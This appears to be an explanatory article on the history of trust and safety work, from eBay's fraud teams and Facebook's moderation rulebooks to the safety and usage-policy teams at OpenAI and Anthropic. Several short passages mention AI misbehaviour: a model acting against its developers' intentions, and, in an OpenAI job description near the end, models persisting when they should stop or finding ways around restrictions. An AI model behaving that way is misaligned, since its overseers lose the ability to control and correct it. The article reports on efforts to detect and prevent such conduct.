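# Trust and safety teams inside AI developers

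## What is trust and safety?

Trust and safety is the work of setting rules for a product's users, detecting abuse and enforcing the rules. It took shape at online marketplaces in the late 1990s and expanded at social networks such as Facebook and YouTube. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now also have trust and safety teams. These teams write policies, investigate fraud, build detection software and review appeals.

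Much of the harm that trust and safety teams deal with comes from products that are working properly. In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues define the subject as the study of online abuse that hurts real people, and add that the abusers are often "using products the way they are designed to work". They give the example of a messaging app that correctly delivers a threat to hurt the recipient's family. At an AI developer, the matching term is misuse, which means harm that a person causes with a model that is working as designed.

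Specialists outside trust and safety start from different problems. Safety engineers work to prevent accidents by analysing how a system can fail. Information security specialists work to protect systems and data from attackers. Catastrophic-risk teams at AI developers study dangers such as mass-casualty weapons or loss of control over AI.

### Auctions and fraud

For most of the 1990s, the people who ran websites and chat rooms moderated them themselves, deleting comments and blocking spammers as they saw fit. Almost no technology company had a dedicated team for this before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA).

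eBay had a reason to start early. Its auctions connected strangers, and the company never held the goods. Boyd (2002), in *In Community We Trust*, describes the process: the winning bidder paid first and the seller shipped the item once the money arrived, so a dishonest seller could simply keep the payment. Sellers had their own troubles with winners who never paid. In 1999 a thirteen-year-old bid more than $3 million on various items. How common such trouble was depends on whom one believes. Online auctions accounted for 78% of the complaints that reached a consumer group's internet fraud service, while eBay's chief executive claimed that 99.97% of users had a good experience.

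eBay's original defence was reputation. Buyer and seller could leave public feedback on each other after every sale, which gave both a motive to behave. Insurance came later, as did escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. The name appeared around the same time. Cryst and colleagues trace it to a 1999 press release in which eBay introduced its "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", with escrow and customer support. "Trust" meant trust among users and in eBay itself; "safety" meant keeping users safe. By that June the site was leading bidders through a checklist of SafeHarbor options with each bid, as Ginty (1999) reported in *eBay Launches Redesigned Site*. Whether eBay coined the phrase is less certain, and Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, treats its origin as unknown.

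In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a new "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which tried to spot fraud before buyers paid. That year Joseph Sullivan left the Justice Department to become a senior counsel in the same area. The Nation's *Buyer Beware* (2003) reported that Sullivan offered law enforcement officials extensive access to customers' personal information. The payment company PayPal, by then part of eBay, also used the phrase to mean protection from fraud. When PayPal (2003) announced cover of up to $500 for eBay buyers, an executive credited its "trust and safety capabilities".

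### Rulebooks for speech

Social networks had to make decisions about speech, and a wrong decision about speech is much harder to recognise than a missing parcel. In mid-2006, sixty people at YouTube reviewed all the videos that users flagged. Ten of them worked in shifts around the clock to handle breaches of the terms of service, using a one-page list of things to remove, such as animal abuse and visible nudity.

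For *The New Governors* (2018), Klonick interviewed the people who ran these early teams and heard much the same about Facebook. Moderators there learned a rule of thumb, "Feel bad? Take it down", and worked from a single page of things to delete. Dave Willner, who later led trust and safety at OpenAI, remembered the page as "things like Hitler and naked people". Willner said the list wasn't wrong, but it didn't explain why those items were on it.

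In 2009 Willner wrote most of a fuller rulebook, roughly 15,000 words long, intended to lead any two moderators to the same decision about the same post. Forty moderators would disagree about what words like "racist" and "mean" covered, so Willner replaced value judgements with things a moderator could observe. Willner's example was that moderators can't consistently delete photos of ugly clothes but can delete photos of orange hats. Klonick points out that this involves a tradeoff lawyers know from the contrast between standards and rules. Precise rules are easy to apply and leave less room for a moderator's whims, but they also prohibit some harmless material and miss harmful material that falls outside their wording.

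American law required little of this. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post and leaves them free to moderate it. Copyright law was an exception, and it pushed companies to set up formal complaint procedures. Klonick attributes the rest of platforms' moderation partly to a sense of corporate responsibility, but more to business interests, because platforms that offend their users' norms lose users.

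The legal scholar Danielle Citron, who advised several platforms in those years, puts more weight on advertisers. In an interview with Jackson (2025), *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, Citron recalled that in early 2009 Del Harvey and one colleague handled Twitter's response to abuse. Substantial funding came around 2014, after harassment campaigns against women in gaming and the leak of celebrities' nude photographs, when advertisers objected to appearing beside rape threats. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, added there that staff had often warned about a problem for a year before a public scandal made their companies listen. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work.

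### Abuse, policy and content

These teams combine three traditions. The oldest is fighting abuse, meaning spam, fraud and fake accounts. A spammer might use a script to register a thousand accounts and send the same advertisement from each. Each message may be inoffensive on its own, so the team looks for patterns of behaviour, such as a burst of registrations from one source. The spammer changes the pattern as soon as accounts start to disappear. In a talk published as STVP's *Coping with Fraud* (2024), a PayPal insider described the company's early years as a race against Russian mobsters, with whom it had a "perverse symbiotic relationship". Against organised groups like these, teams also use threat intelligence, which means investigating who is behind the abuse and how they work, and sharing the findings.

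Enforcing policy is more like running a small legal system. *eBay* (Baron and Hoyt, 2001) describes how the company added its own rules to public law, which someone then had to apply. *Law Supply Demand*, Harvard Law School's profile of the former prosecutor Rob Chesnut, describes eBay's deputy general counsel worrying about lawn darts, a garden toy that the United States bans from sale. A marketplace today would remove the listing, warn the seller, suspend the account if it happened again, and consider any appeal. Enforcement covers whatever a company does about a violation, from a warning or blocked answer to a ban. According to TSPA, appeals were an afterthought on early sites, and platforms have since added milder penalties such as labels and reduced visibility. An AI developer's equivalent of marketplace rules is its usage policy, the published rules on what people may do with its models.

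Content moderation means deciding whether particular posts, images or messages break a platform's rules, and acting on the decision. For example, Facebook's policy team devised a test for posts that users reported as threats, based on four elements: time, place, method and target. If a post specified any three, moderators removed it, and the company notified the authorities where appropriate. The test is quick, and two moderators will usually agree on the result. But it doesn't lead to the removal of a frightening message that names only a victim and a weapon.

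People cannot read everything on a large platform, so platforms detect much of the harmful content and activity with classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as allowed and forbidden. A false positive is a harmless post or user that a classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flags. If a classifier flags 1,000 posts and 900 of them break the rules, its precision is 90%. If the platform has 3,000 rule-breaking posts in all, the classifier's recall is 30%. Prevalence is the share of all activity that is harmful. When prevalence is very low, even an accurate classifier can flag more innocent users than guilty ones.

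### A profession, more or less

The field gained its main institutions within about two years. TSPA dates from 2020 and the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* from 2021. TSPA held its first TrustCon conference in Palo Alto in September 2022, and a research conference followed over the next two days (Hendrix, 2022, *Trust and Safety Comes of Age?*). The journal's founders wanted smaller companies to have a place to read what large platforms learn about online harm, since those platforms study it at length but rarely publish their findings.

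For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety practitioners. They hesitate to call the occupation a profession because it requires no formal training or licence. Their interviewees had studied subjects including political science, social work and computer science, and many of the early practitioners among them had entered the field by accident. The interviewees said they wanted to protect users, but an earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews, concluded that practitioners mainly protect their companies. Some of the disagreement may arise because Shulruff and Menking recruited people at events and through personal referrals, which probably favours those most attached to the field.

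A fairly small core staff writes the rules and builds the tools, and far more contractors apply them. Facebook began outsourcing moderation in January 2009, when it opened its Dublin office, and later set up a team in Hyderabad. Until then, most of its moderators had worked in Palo Alto and resembled the American college students who used the site, so they could rely largely on a shared gut feeling. Contractors on other continents could not, which is one reason the internal rules eventually grew to more than eighty pages. Outsourcing firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs now manage much of this work. According to Blackwell, the typical contract moderator reviews hundreds of items a day for low pay, has seconds to make each decision, and must memorise a complicated policy that keeps changing.

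This arrangement makes the workforce hard to count. TSPA estimates that there are more than 100,000 practitioners worldwide, though its own membership is a little over two thousand. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reports 40,000 people in "safety and security", a broader category than trust and safety. Shulruff and Menking write that most trust and safety professionals are not content moderators, but they use "professionals" only for technology companies' own employees, which excludes the outsourcing firms' staff.

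### Layoffs and the turn to compliance

The growth reversed in late 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and cut its workforce in half. According to Blackwell, nearly a third of the trust and safety team lost their jobs. Musk also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts, and within weeks the average proportion of hate speech on the platform had quadrupled. Because the layoffs and reinstatements happened so close together, it is unclear from this figure how much of the increase was due to the layoffs. Meta, Google and Microsoft also had rolling layoffs, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025).

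Nobody outside the companies knows how large the trust and safety cuts were. Meta declined to tell KQED how many of its layoffs were in trust and safety, according to *With Mass Social Media Layoffs, Researchers Warn of Rise in Hate Speech*. Allen, now at the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people in the field, has seen little sign that layoffs singled out trust and safety, except for partnership teams and user researchers at Meta. The researchers ran surveys and focus groups that asked people about their bad experiences, and Allen takes their departure as a sign that companies no longer want to look for harm.

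For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed twenty practitioners from gaming, marketplace and AI companies about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary of the study, extreme content, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding of the work had worn people down. One participant, whom Tech Policy Press quotes in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, suspected that companies were trying "to test the boundaries of how little moderation they can do". Twenty interviews are weak evidence of what executives intend, though they are good evidence of morale. But that suspicion fits Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking and significantly reduce automated detection.

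Citron and Waldman accept that companies have been firing trust and safety staff and removing safety features, but they think the field is turning from a broad effort into compliance work rather than disappearing. In the broad version, people from across a company consider rules, product design and users' experience together. Citron's example is Twitter in the later 2010s, when its chief executive backed the general counsel's push for healthier conversation, which also affected the products. In the compliance version, a single department documents that the company has followed the required procedures. The main law behind this concern is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to be transparent and accountable.

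Ari Waldman, who has done field research inside technology companies, compares the process to a game of telephone. Lawyers turn a statute into memos, managers turn the memos into product plans, and engineers turn the plans into code, each with their own idea of what the job is. The original purpose may be lost by the end, even if nobody set out to do the minimum. Waldman therefore argues that cost-cutting isn't a sufficient explanation, and that the shift would have done harm even without layoffs.

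Jackson (2025), reviewing a draft in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, objects that it barely discusses politics until late in the argument. Jackson argues that social pressure and the threat of regulation secured many of the field's achievements, and that the recent failures come from companies that no longer fear the consequences. Jackson's argument seems more convincing on Meta's retreat. The company announced its changes shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, when American law still left platforms largely to govern themselves, so too much compliance can hardly have been the cause. Waldman replies that blaming Trump or Musk makes a long trend look like an aberration. Practitioners do not seem to fear regulation. When the Integrity Institute surveyed its members, 84% wanted more regulation of social media, though Allen added that the type of policy "really, really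 matters".

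## How did trust and safety reach AI developers?

OpenAI began doing trust and safety work in June 2020, about twenty months before it appointed a head of trust and safety. The first staff rediscovered much of what eBay and Facebook had already learned, and veterans of online platforms later took charge. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reorganised the work, mostly under names other than "trust and safety".

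### Vetting customers

In June 2020 OpenAI started offering access to GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. Customers' software sent text to the model through an API, a connection between programs, and got the continuation back without receiving a copy of the model. One of the three reasons OpenAI gave for this arrangement was misuse. The company could cut off a customer who did harm, but it could not have taken back copies of the model that people had downloaded.

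This meant someone had to decide which customers to accept. At first OpenAI reviewed every application built on GPT-3 before its developer could launch it. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky it was, and what the developer would do about misuse. They also asked how open-ended it was, because a program that lets anyone generate unlimited text on any subject is easier to abuse than one that only summarises meeting notes. OpenAI could still end access after approval over harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

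For a time, OpenAI asked developers to submit a review form with a short video of each feature, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Developers also had to list their precautions, such as filters, limits on the length of text, or people checking the output. They usually heard back within two working days. The process resembles the checks that app stores make before they list an app, and platform abuse teams had already fought spam and astroturfing for years. But OpenAI did not name either as its model, so the idea that it borrowed from them at this stage is an inference.

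Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage its product safety processes. The company then had about 180 employees, roughly 30 of them on the team that turned research into products. Adler's job was trust and safety work under a different title. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he described it as settling which uses the company would accept, turning that into policy, detecting violations, and deciding what to do about them.

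OpenAI had no content policy at first, so there was little to enforce. Its terms of service prohibited obvious abuses such as illegal surveillance, but staff had not decided what limits to set on erotica or racist violence. They could not have enforced such limits anyway, because the company's content filter was, in Adler's words, "really, really inaccurate". One of Adler's first projects was to adjust how confident the filter had to be before it flagged a text. Raising this threshold reduces false flags but lets more violations through. Adler found small improvements on both counts, and later worked on a replacement filter and on the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers.

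About a week after Adler arrived, OpenAI announced that several senior staff were leaving to found Anthropic. Adler's second-hand understanding is that they did not object to selling AI as such, but thought OpenAI had started too early, partly because it lacked the technical means to govern how people used the model.

### AI Dungeon

Those means proved inadequate in the spring of 2021. AI Dungeon was a text adventure game from Latitude, a start-up in Utah. A player typed what their character did, and a language model wrote what happened next. The game attracted 100,000 players in its first month, December 2019, and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. OpenAI also exempted Latitude from the filters it imposed on most customers.

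That April, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were steering the game into sexual scenes involving children. It told Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some content moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Enforcing the decision was much harder than making it. Latitude's new filter warned players who mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". Players also objected to Latitude's plan to have people read flagged stories, which they considered private. Many of the stories were sexual but involved only adults, which Latitude still allowed. One player, who had downloaded a large number of stories through a security flaw, analysed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31%. This rough measure doesn't show how many stories broke the rule about children.

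Latitude gives a different account of how this began. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company noticed early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and was the one to approach OpenAI. OpenAI then tightened its content policy and gave Latitude a choice between building a filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence altogether. Latitude rushed out its own filter, and its automatic system banned some players by mistake. The company says OpenAI's requirements also forced it to have people review stories, which it stopped doing in August 2021.

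Latitude had given the model behind AI Dungeon extra training on stories that turned out to contain unsafe material, and Latitude says that OpenAI's original model had learned from unsafe material too. As a result, the game sometimes produced forbidden scenes unprompted, and Latitude banned some players for text they hadn't written. Platforms rarely face this problem, because a moderator can usually assume that whoever posted something meant to post it. In AI Dungeon, the player and the model wrote each story together, so a forbidden sentence didn't prove that the player had done anything wrong.

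Otherwise the affair was much like earlier ones at social networks, with a scandal followed by a hurried rule, a clumsy filter and angry users. People noticed the similarity at the time, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) presented a game written largely by a machine as another moderation problem.

After months of debate, OpenAI banned all erotic uses. Adler later explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Staff had no wish to be "morality police", Adler wrote, but users were forming intense emotional attachments to chatbots, and the company had no safe way to manage that. OpenAI (2021) publicly gave a narrower reason, that its system could not reliably tell harmful adult content from acceptable adult content. Both reasons may well be true. But Adler wrote the essay in 2025, when chatbots' effects on mental health had become a public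 controversy, to oppose OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again. Those circumstances may have affected what the essay emphasised.

### The first list of rules

The ban was part of a longer list of prohibited content that OpenAI published in November 2021, when it ended the waiting list for GPT-3. The list covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. Customers could not knowingly generate such material or let others generate it, which made companies like Latitude responsible for policing their own players.

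Most of these categories would have been familiar to a Facebook moderator. The ban on political campaigning was stricter than a social network's rules would usually be, since candidates routinely campaign there. It is unclear whether OpenAI copied a platform's rulebook. Dave Willner, who had written most of Facebook's, began advising OpenAI at some point after leaving Airbnb in 2021, but his published biography doesn't give the month he started, and OpenAI credited nobody from a platform in its announcement. Companies that try to stop people from abusing text may simply arrive at similar lists.

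OpenAI still required approval for large-scale applications, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Peter Welinder of OpenAI told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low". This was only partly reassuring, because the rate excluded any misuse OpenAI had not detected.

### Propaganda expected, spam found

Four months later OpenAI published a more candid account, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company's researchers had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and had worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. They had therefore designed the early rules and detection systems around misleading political text and, for the programming model Codex, malware. OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much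 wider range of purposes, including writing spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and had foreseen others but not how common they would be.

As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. It expected propagandists to use the model for long misleading articles, which they had previously written by hand. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which can draw attention to misleading content elsewhere, might be the greater danger.

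OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Academic tests had been little help in finding problems. Some measured only a narrow issue, such as gender bias about occupations, while others used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model will write when people use it freely. The company instead built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

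An experienced platform investigator might have predicted the spam, since spammers have an obvious use for a tool that writes endless variations of an advertisement. But the evidence for a gap between the misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it found is weaker than it looks. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, and a careful influence operation is harder to detect than bulk advertising, so OpenAI may have missed some of the propaganda it had feared.

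The eight authors included Adler and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, but not Willner, who had become head of trust and safety the month before. OpenAI's staff seem to have reached these conclusions largely through experience with GPT-3.

### Willner at OpenAI

Dave Willner's appointment at OpenAI is direct evidence of the link to the platforms. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's page *Dave Willner*, he started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and built the team that maintains its content rules. He left in 2013 and advised several start-ups before joining Airbnb in 2015 to build a community policy team, and later also took charge of quality and training for its trust staff. He joined OpenAI as a consultant and then became its first head of trust and safety. Neowin dates that appointment to February 2022,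 nine months before the launch of ChatGPT.

A 2023 Integrity Institute podcast gives some idea of the daily work. Willner appeared on it with Todor Markov, a machine learning researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The programme notes, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, list as topics moderation, why "T&S" sometimes stands for "Tradeoffs and Sadness", and red-teaming (trying to make a system fail or cause harm).

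Some of the work was familiar to trust and safety workers. In the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, its executive director, Sahar Massachi, recounts that on the day OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E, someone had to stop it from showing penises. The team also had to think about how to keep a chatbot well-mannered, and discussed how far those manners can be trusted. A popular joke about this concern portrays a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask.

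Massachi, who joined the conversation as a guest host, concluded with good reason that Willner and Markov were "integrity workers" like those at social networks. They weighed tradeoffs, designed for users who would try to get around the rules, and found it more useful to think about bad actors than about bad text. He also counted AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, as integrity work because it too involves tradeoffs and incentives. This is less convincing, because so does a lot of other work, and an alignment researcher may study a model that misbehaves when no user is trying to abuse it. Massachi also heads an association for integrity workers, which gives him some reason to define the field broadly.

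Willner left OpenAI in July 2023. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*, Willner described having to choose between young children and "a super intense job". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took over the team, and Willner agreed to advise the company until the end of the year. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, Willner later co-founded Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content.

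Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had moderated posts, videos and search results for years before they released chatbots, so they already had trust and safety departments to draw on. Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) named both among the companies where such departments had become prominent. The existence of these departments doesn't show how much of the chatbot work they took on.

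### Anthropic's Safeguards team

Anthropic originally used the same name as the platforms, "Trust and Safety". Anthropic (2024) announced that its "Acceptable Use Policy" would become its "Usage Policy" that June, and an early version under the new title assigned enforcement to the "Trust and Safety Team". By February 2025, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) assigned the same work, in nearly the same words, to the "Safeguards Team". The page also gave figures for banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans, much like a social network's transparency report. Anthropic's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safeguards* shows that the two names are related, since it lists the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". It also lists experience with integrity, spam, fraud or abuse as a preferred qualification.

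When the team still had its old name, Anthropic advertised for an enforcement lead. The advertisement described a structure that would be familiar to someone who had worked in trust and safety at an online platform, with one group for product policy and another for enforcement. The lead would oversee cases from detection through to appeal, and might have to look at sexual, violent or disturbing material.

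Some of the team's leaders also came from platforms. Colleen Mearn, who runs enforcement and operations for Safeguards, led policy and enforcement at YouTube on subjects including medical misinformation, then ran trust and safety operations at the audio app Clubhouse, according to McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*. Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence, built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and earlier worked on countering violent extremism at Google, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*.

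The team now does more than these people did before. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes staff who write the usage policy and ban accounts, but also test models before release and work with the training teams on how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Platforms have no equivalent of this training work, because the posts they moderate come from users. A research group within Safeguards, which Anthropic introduced on its alignment blog, works on detecting both misuse and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The hiring post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* adds protection against dangerous capabilities. That work became more urgent when the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The broader remit may be why Anthropic chose a broader name, although the timing is the only evidence for that.

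### OpenAI divides the work

At OpenAI, several teams now do the work that Willner's title once covered. Writing rules is a separate job. Lawfare's *Values in AI*, a podcast episode from August 2025, features Brian Fuller, a product policy leader at the company. The name "trust and safety" survives mainly in operations. OpenAI's *Content Integrity Analyst*, a 2026 job advertisement, places "Trust & Safety Operations" within the customer support organisation, where analysts investigate difficult cases and apply the usage policy. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst* extends the name to "Trust, Safety & Risk Operations" and includes fraud, scams and regulatory compliance, which is close to what eBay meant by "trust and safety" in 1999.

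OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team handles organised abuse. Its best-known member, Ben Nimmo, was a journalist before he investigated influence operations, first independently and later at the research company Graphika and at Meta. In 2019 Nimmo discovered a huge, clumsy network of Chinese propaganda accounts and named it Spamouflage. He was at Meta when it removed many of the network's accounts, and he joined OpenAI in about early 2024. In OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), Nimmo compared Spamouflage with the smaller Chinese networks OpenAI was now finding, and guessed that their operators had grown tired of losing a thousand accounts at once. An investigator could hardly make that comparison without having followed the earlier campaign, so AI developers gained knowledge of particular adversaries from the platforms, as well as job titles and rules.

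The team also handles child safety enforcement. OpenAI's job listing *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* lists experience with child abuse cases or comparable trust and safety work as a qualification. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026 as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Intelligence and Investigations was still recruiting under its own name that September.

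Another of the team's vacancies, *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, takes its job title from platforms, where abuse investigators look for the people behind accounts. At OpenAI, the investigator would instead look for models that act with growing independence, persist when they should stop, or find ways around restrictions. OpenAI accepts backgrounds in trust and safety, AI safety and security, and asks for at least six years of experience in investigations, threat analysis or research.

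## How are AI usage policies written?

The rules these teams enforce are contract terms, set out in a developer's terms of service or in the licence of a downloadable model. A user who breaks them can lose access. Public libraries have long had similar policies for their computers, and some now forbid patrons to make guns or swastikas with a library's 3D printer. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, considers the printer rules among the closest precedents for AI usage policies, since a 3D printer is also a general-purpose machine that can make harmful things.

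Staff writing a usage policy first decide which harms they want to prevent, then draft public rules against them. They also need internal guidance detailed enough for two reviewers to reach the same decision about the same conversation.

### From harms to rules

Anthropic's Safeguards team uses what it calls the Unified Harm Framework to consider how a use of Claude might cause harm in five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. Staff also consider the likelihood and potential scale of the misuse. If a chatbot befriended lonely pensioners to sell them bad investments, the obvious harm would be economic, but staff using the framework would also consider the pensioners' distress when they found out and the manipulation itself, which is a harm to autonomy.

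Anthropic describes the framework as a lens for thinking about harm "rather than a formal grading system". It produces no score, so two people could agree on every dimension of harm and still disagree about whether to ban something. It is probably most useful for making sure people don't overlook a kind of harm.

Anthropic then looks for weaknesses through policy vulnerability testing. Outside experts in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health identify areas of concern. Testers give the model difficult prompts in those areas and compare its answers with the policy. Anthropic uses the findings to revise its rules, training and detection systems. Before the 2024 American election, for example, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, to learn when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added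 a banner directing people to up-to-date sources. This is a slightly odd example of policy testing, because the problem was the model's old information, which a new rule for users would not have fixed.

Other rules come from misuse that has already happened. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so it gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns. That section also bans planting misleading websites for search engines and AI systems to draw on, such as a group of supposedly unrelated sites that all confirm the same claim.

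When Anthropic revised its usage policy, it widened its ban on weapons to cover arming drones and the software and components that make weapons work. It had found several attempts to use Claude to develop weapons guidance or control software, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026).

### A ban on promoting violence

A ban on promoting violence shows why a public rule isn't enough. Violence injures people, threats frighten them, and intimidation can keep them from speaking or voting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "facilitate or promote any act of violence or intimidation" against people, animals or property. Another section bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence. OpenAI's shorter wording bans threats and intimidation in one line and "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" in another.

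Suppose three people ask for help. A novelist wants a murder scene narrated by a killer who enjoys it. A historian wants a translation of an old radio broadcast that urged listeners to kill their neighbours. The third wants to improve a message to a former partner. The message mentions where she parks her car.

A reviewer who looks only at the words will get the results backwards, because the murder scene arguably glorifies graphic violence and the broadcast certainly incites it, while the message contains no violence. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed fiction from its ban on impersonation and expressly refuses to accept fiction as an excuse for sexualising minors, but its rules on violence don't mention fiction.

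Internal guidance has to supply what is missing. AI developers keep this guidance private, so the questions below are invented examples. They follow Willner's approach at Facebook of replacing value judgements with things a moderator could observe.

1. Does the text threaten or call for violence against an identifiable living person or an existing group, or try to frighten them?
2. Does anything in the conversation indicate that the user will send the text to the target or publish it as a real message?
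3. Would the text give practical help to someone planning an attack?

A reviewer would find a violation if the answer was yes to both of the first two questions, or to the third. The novelist doesn't violate the policy unless the scene needs a working recipe for poison. The historian doesn't either, because a translation of an old document isn't a new call to violence. The person writing to a former partner does, because the answer to both of the first two questions is yes, even though the message is politely worded.

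Facebook's old test for threats would have missed that message, which has a place and a target but no time or method. But the invented questions also have weaknesses. Someone could disguise a threat as a story by changing the victim's name, then change it back before sending it. The historian might ask for a new broadcast in the style of the old one, aimed at a group that exists today, perhaps for a museum exhibition. The reviewer would have to guess how the text would be used, so the guidance should probably send that case to a more senior colleague.

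The questions are about the text and the conversation because a reviewer usually cannot check who the user is. A rule that allowed violent scenes "for novelists" would allow them for anyone who claimed to be writing a novel.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI lists past changes at the end of its policy, and the early entries are very specific. In February 2021, for example, it clarified that customers may not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval before launching an application, and two weeks later it dropped the requirement to register applications. This ended the vetting of customers that had started with GPT-3. OpenAI instead monitored for violations using both automated and manual methods. In February 2023 it merged its separate rules on uses and on content into one policy.

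OpenAI's January 2024 rewrite of its usage policy is the most disputed. OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer and to give more guidance on particular services. It also deleted a line that prohibited use for "military and warfare", and its list of changes doesn't mention the deletion. Klyman, drawing on press reports, describes the change as a way to make partnerships with militaries easier. OpenAI may well have wanted a clearer document, but that doesn't explain deleting a prohibition, which changes what customers may do.

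The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that took effect on 29 October 2025 applied one set of rules to all the company's products. Customers could not use the products for national security or intelligence without OpenAI's "review and approval". Within two years, OpenAI had moved from explicitly banning military use to letting customers request permission for it.

The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026. Customers now also need approval for law enforcement uses. OpenAI added its existing principles for national security work, which require customers to preserve human judgement and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and restrict mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions for specific uses. It still bans the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional ones,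 so the terms of each agreement presumably determine what an approved military customer may do.

Several smaller edits change who or what a rule covers. The 2025 version prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. A cautious reader might have concluded that people could not ask ChatGPT about their own illnesses. The rule now applies to those who build or offer tools that advise others, and it forbids any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI also changed its human review requirement from high-stakes "decisions" to high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions, which suits models that carry out tasks as well as recommend them. It separated its rules on the sexual abuse of children from those on teenagers' ordinary use of its products, and named sextortion (blackmail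 with sexual images) for the first time.

The longest addition concerns training other models. Users may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to help train a substitute for them, whether by writing training tasks, grading answers or filtering data. OpenAI argues that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the rule depends more on whether the new model competes with OpenAI's than on whether it is dangerous. It applies however capable the new model is, and even if it has excellent safeguards. Developers had commercial reasons for such rules long before this one. In 2024, 16 of the 30 policies in Klyman's sample prohibited using a model to build a competing service.

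OpenAI also began requiring approval for intermediaries, services that give other people direct access to its models. They must adopt safeguards that match OpenAI's standards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with the company, according to another Chinese report, 东方财富网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026). This brings back some of the vetting that OpenAI abandoned in 2022, but only for intermediaries.

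OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifying or incorporating existing restrictions, but explains little about why each was necessary. Anthropic's announcement of its own revision a month earlier explained more, naming the kinds of misuse that had prompted new wording.

### How Anthropic's policy differs

The two companies' current policies took effect eight days apart and ban many of the same serious harms, including child sexual abuse, weapons development, fraud, malware and the promotion of suicide. They differ more on activities that are often legal.

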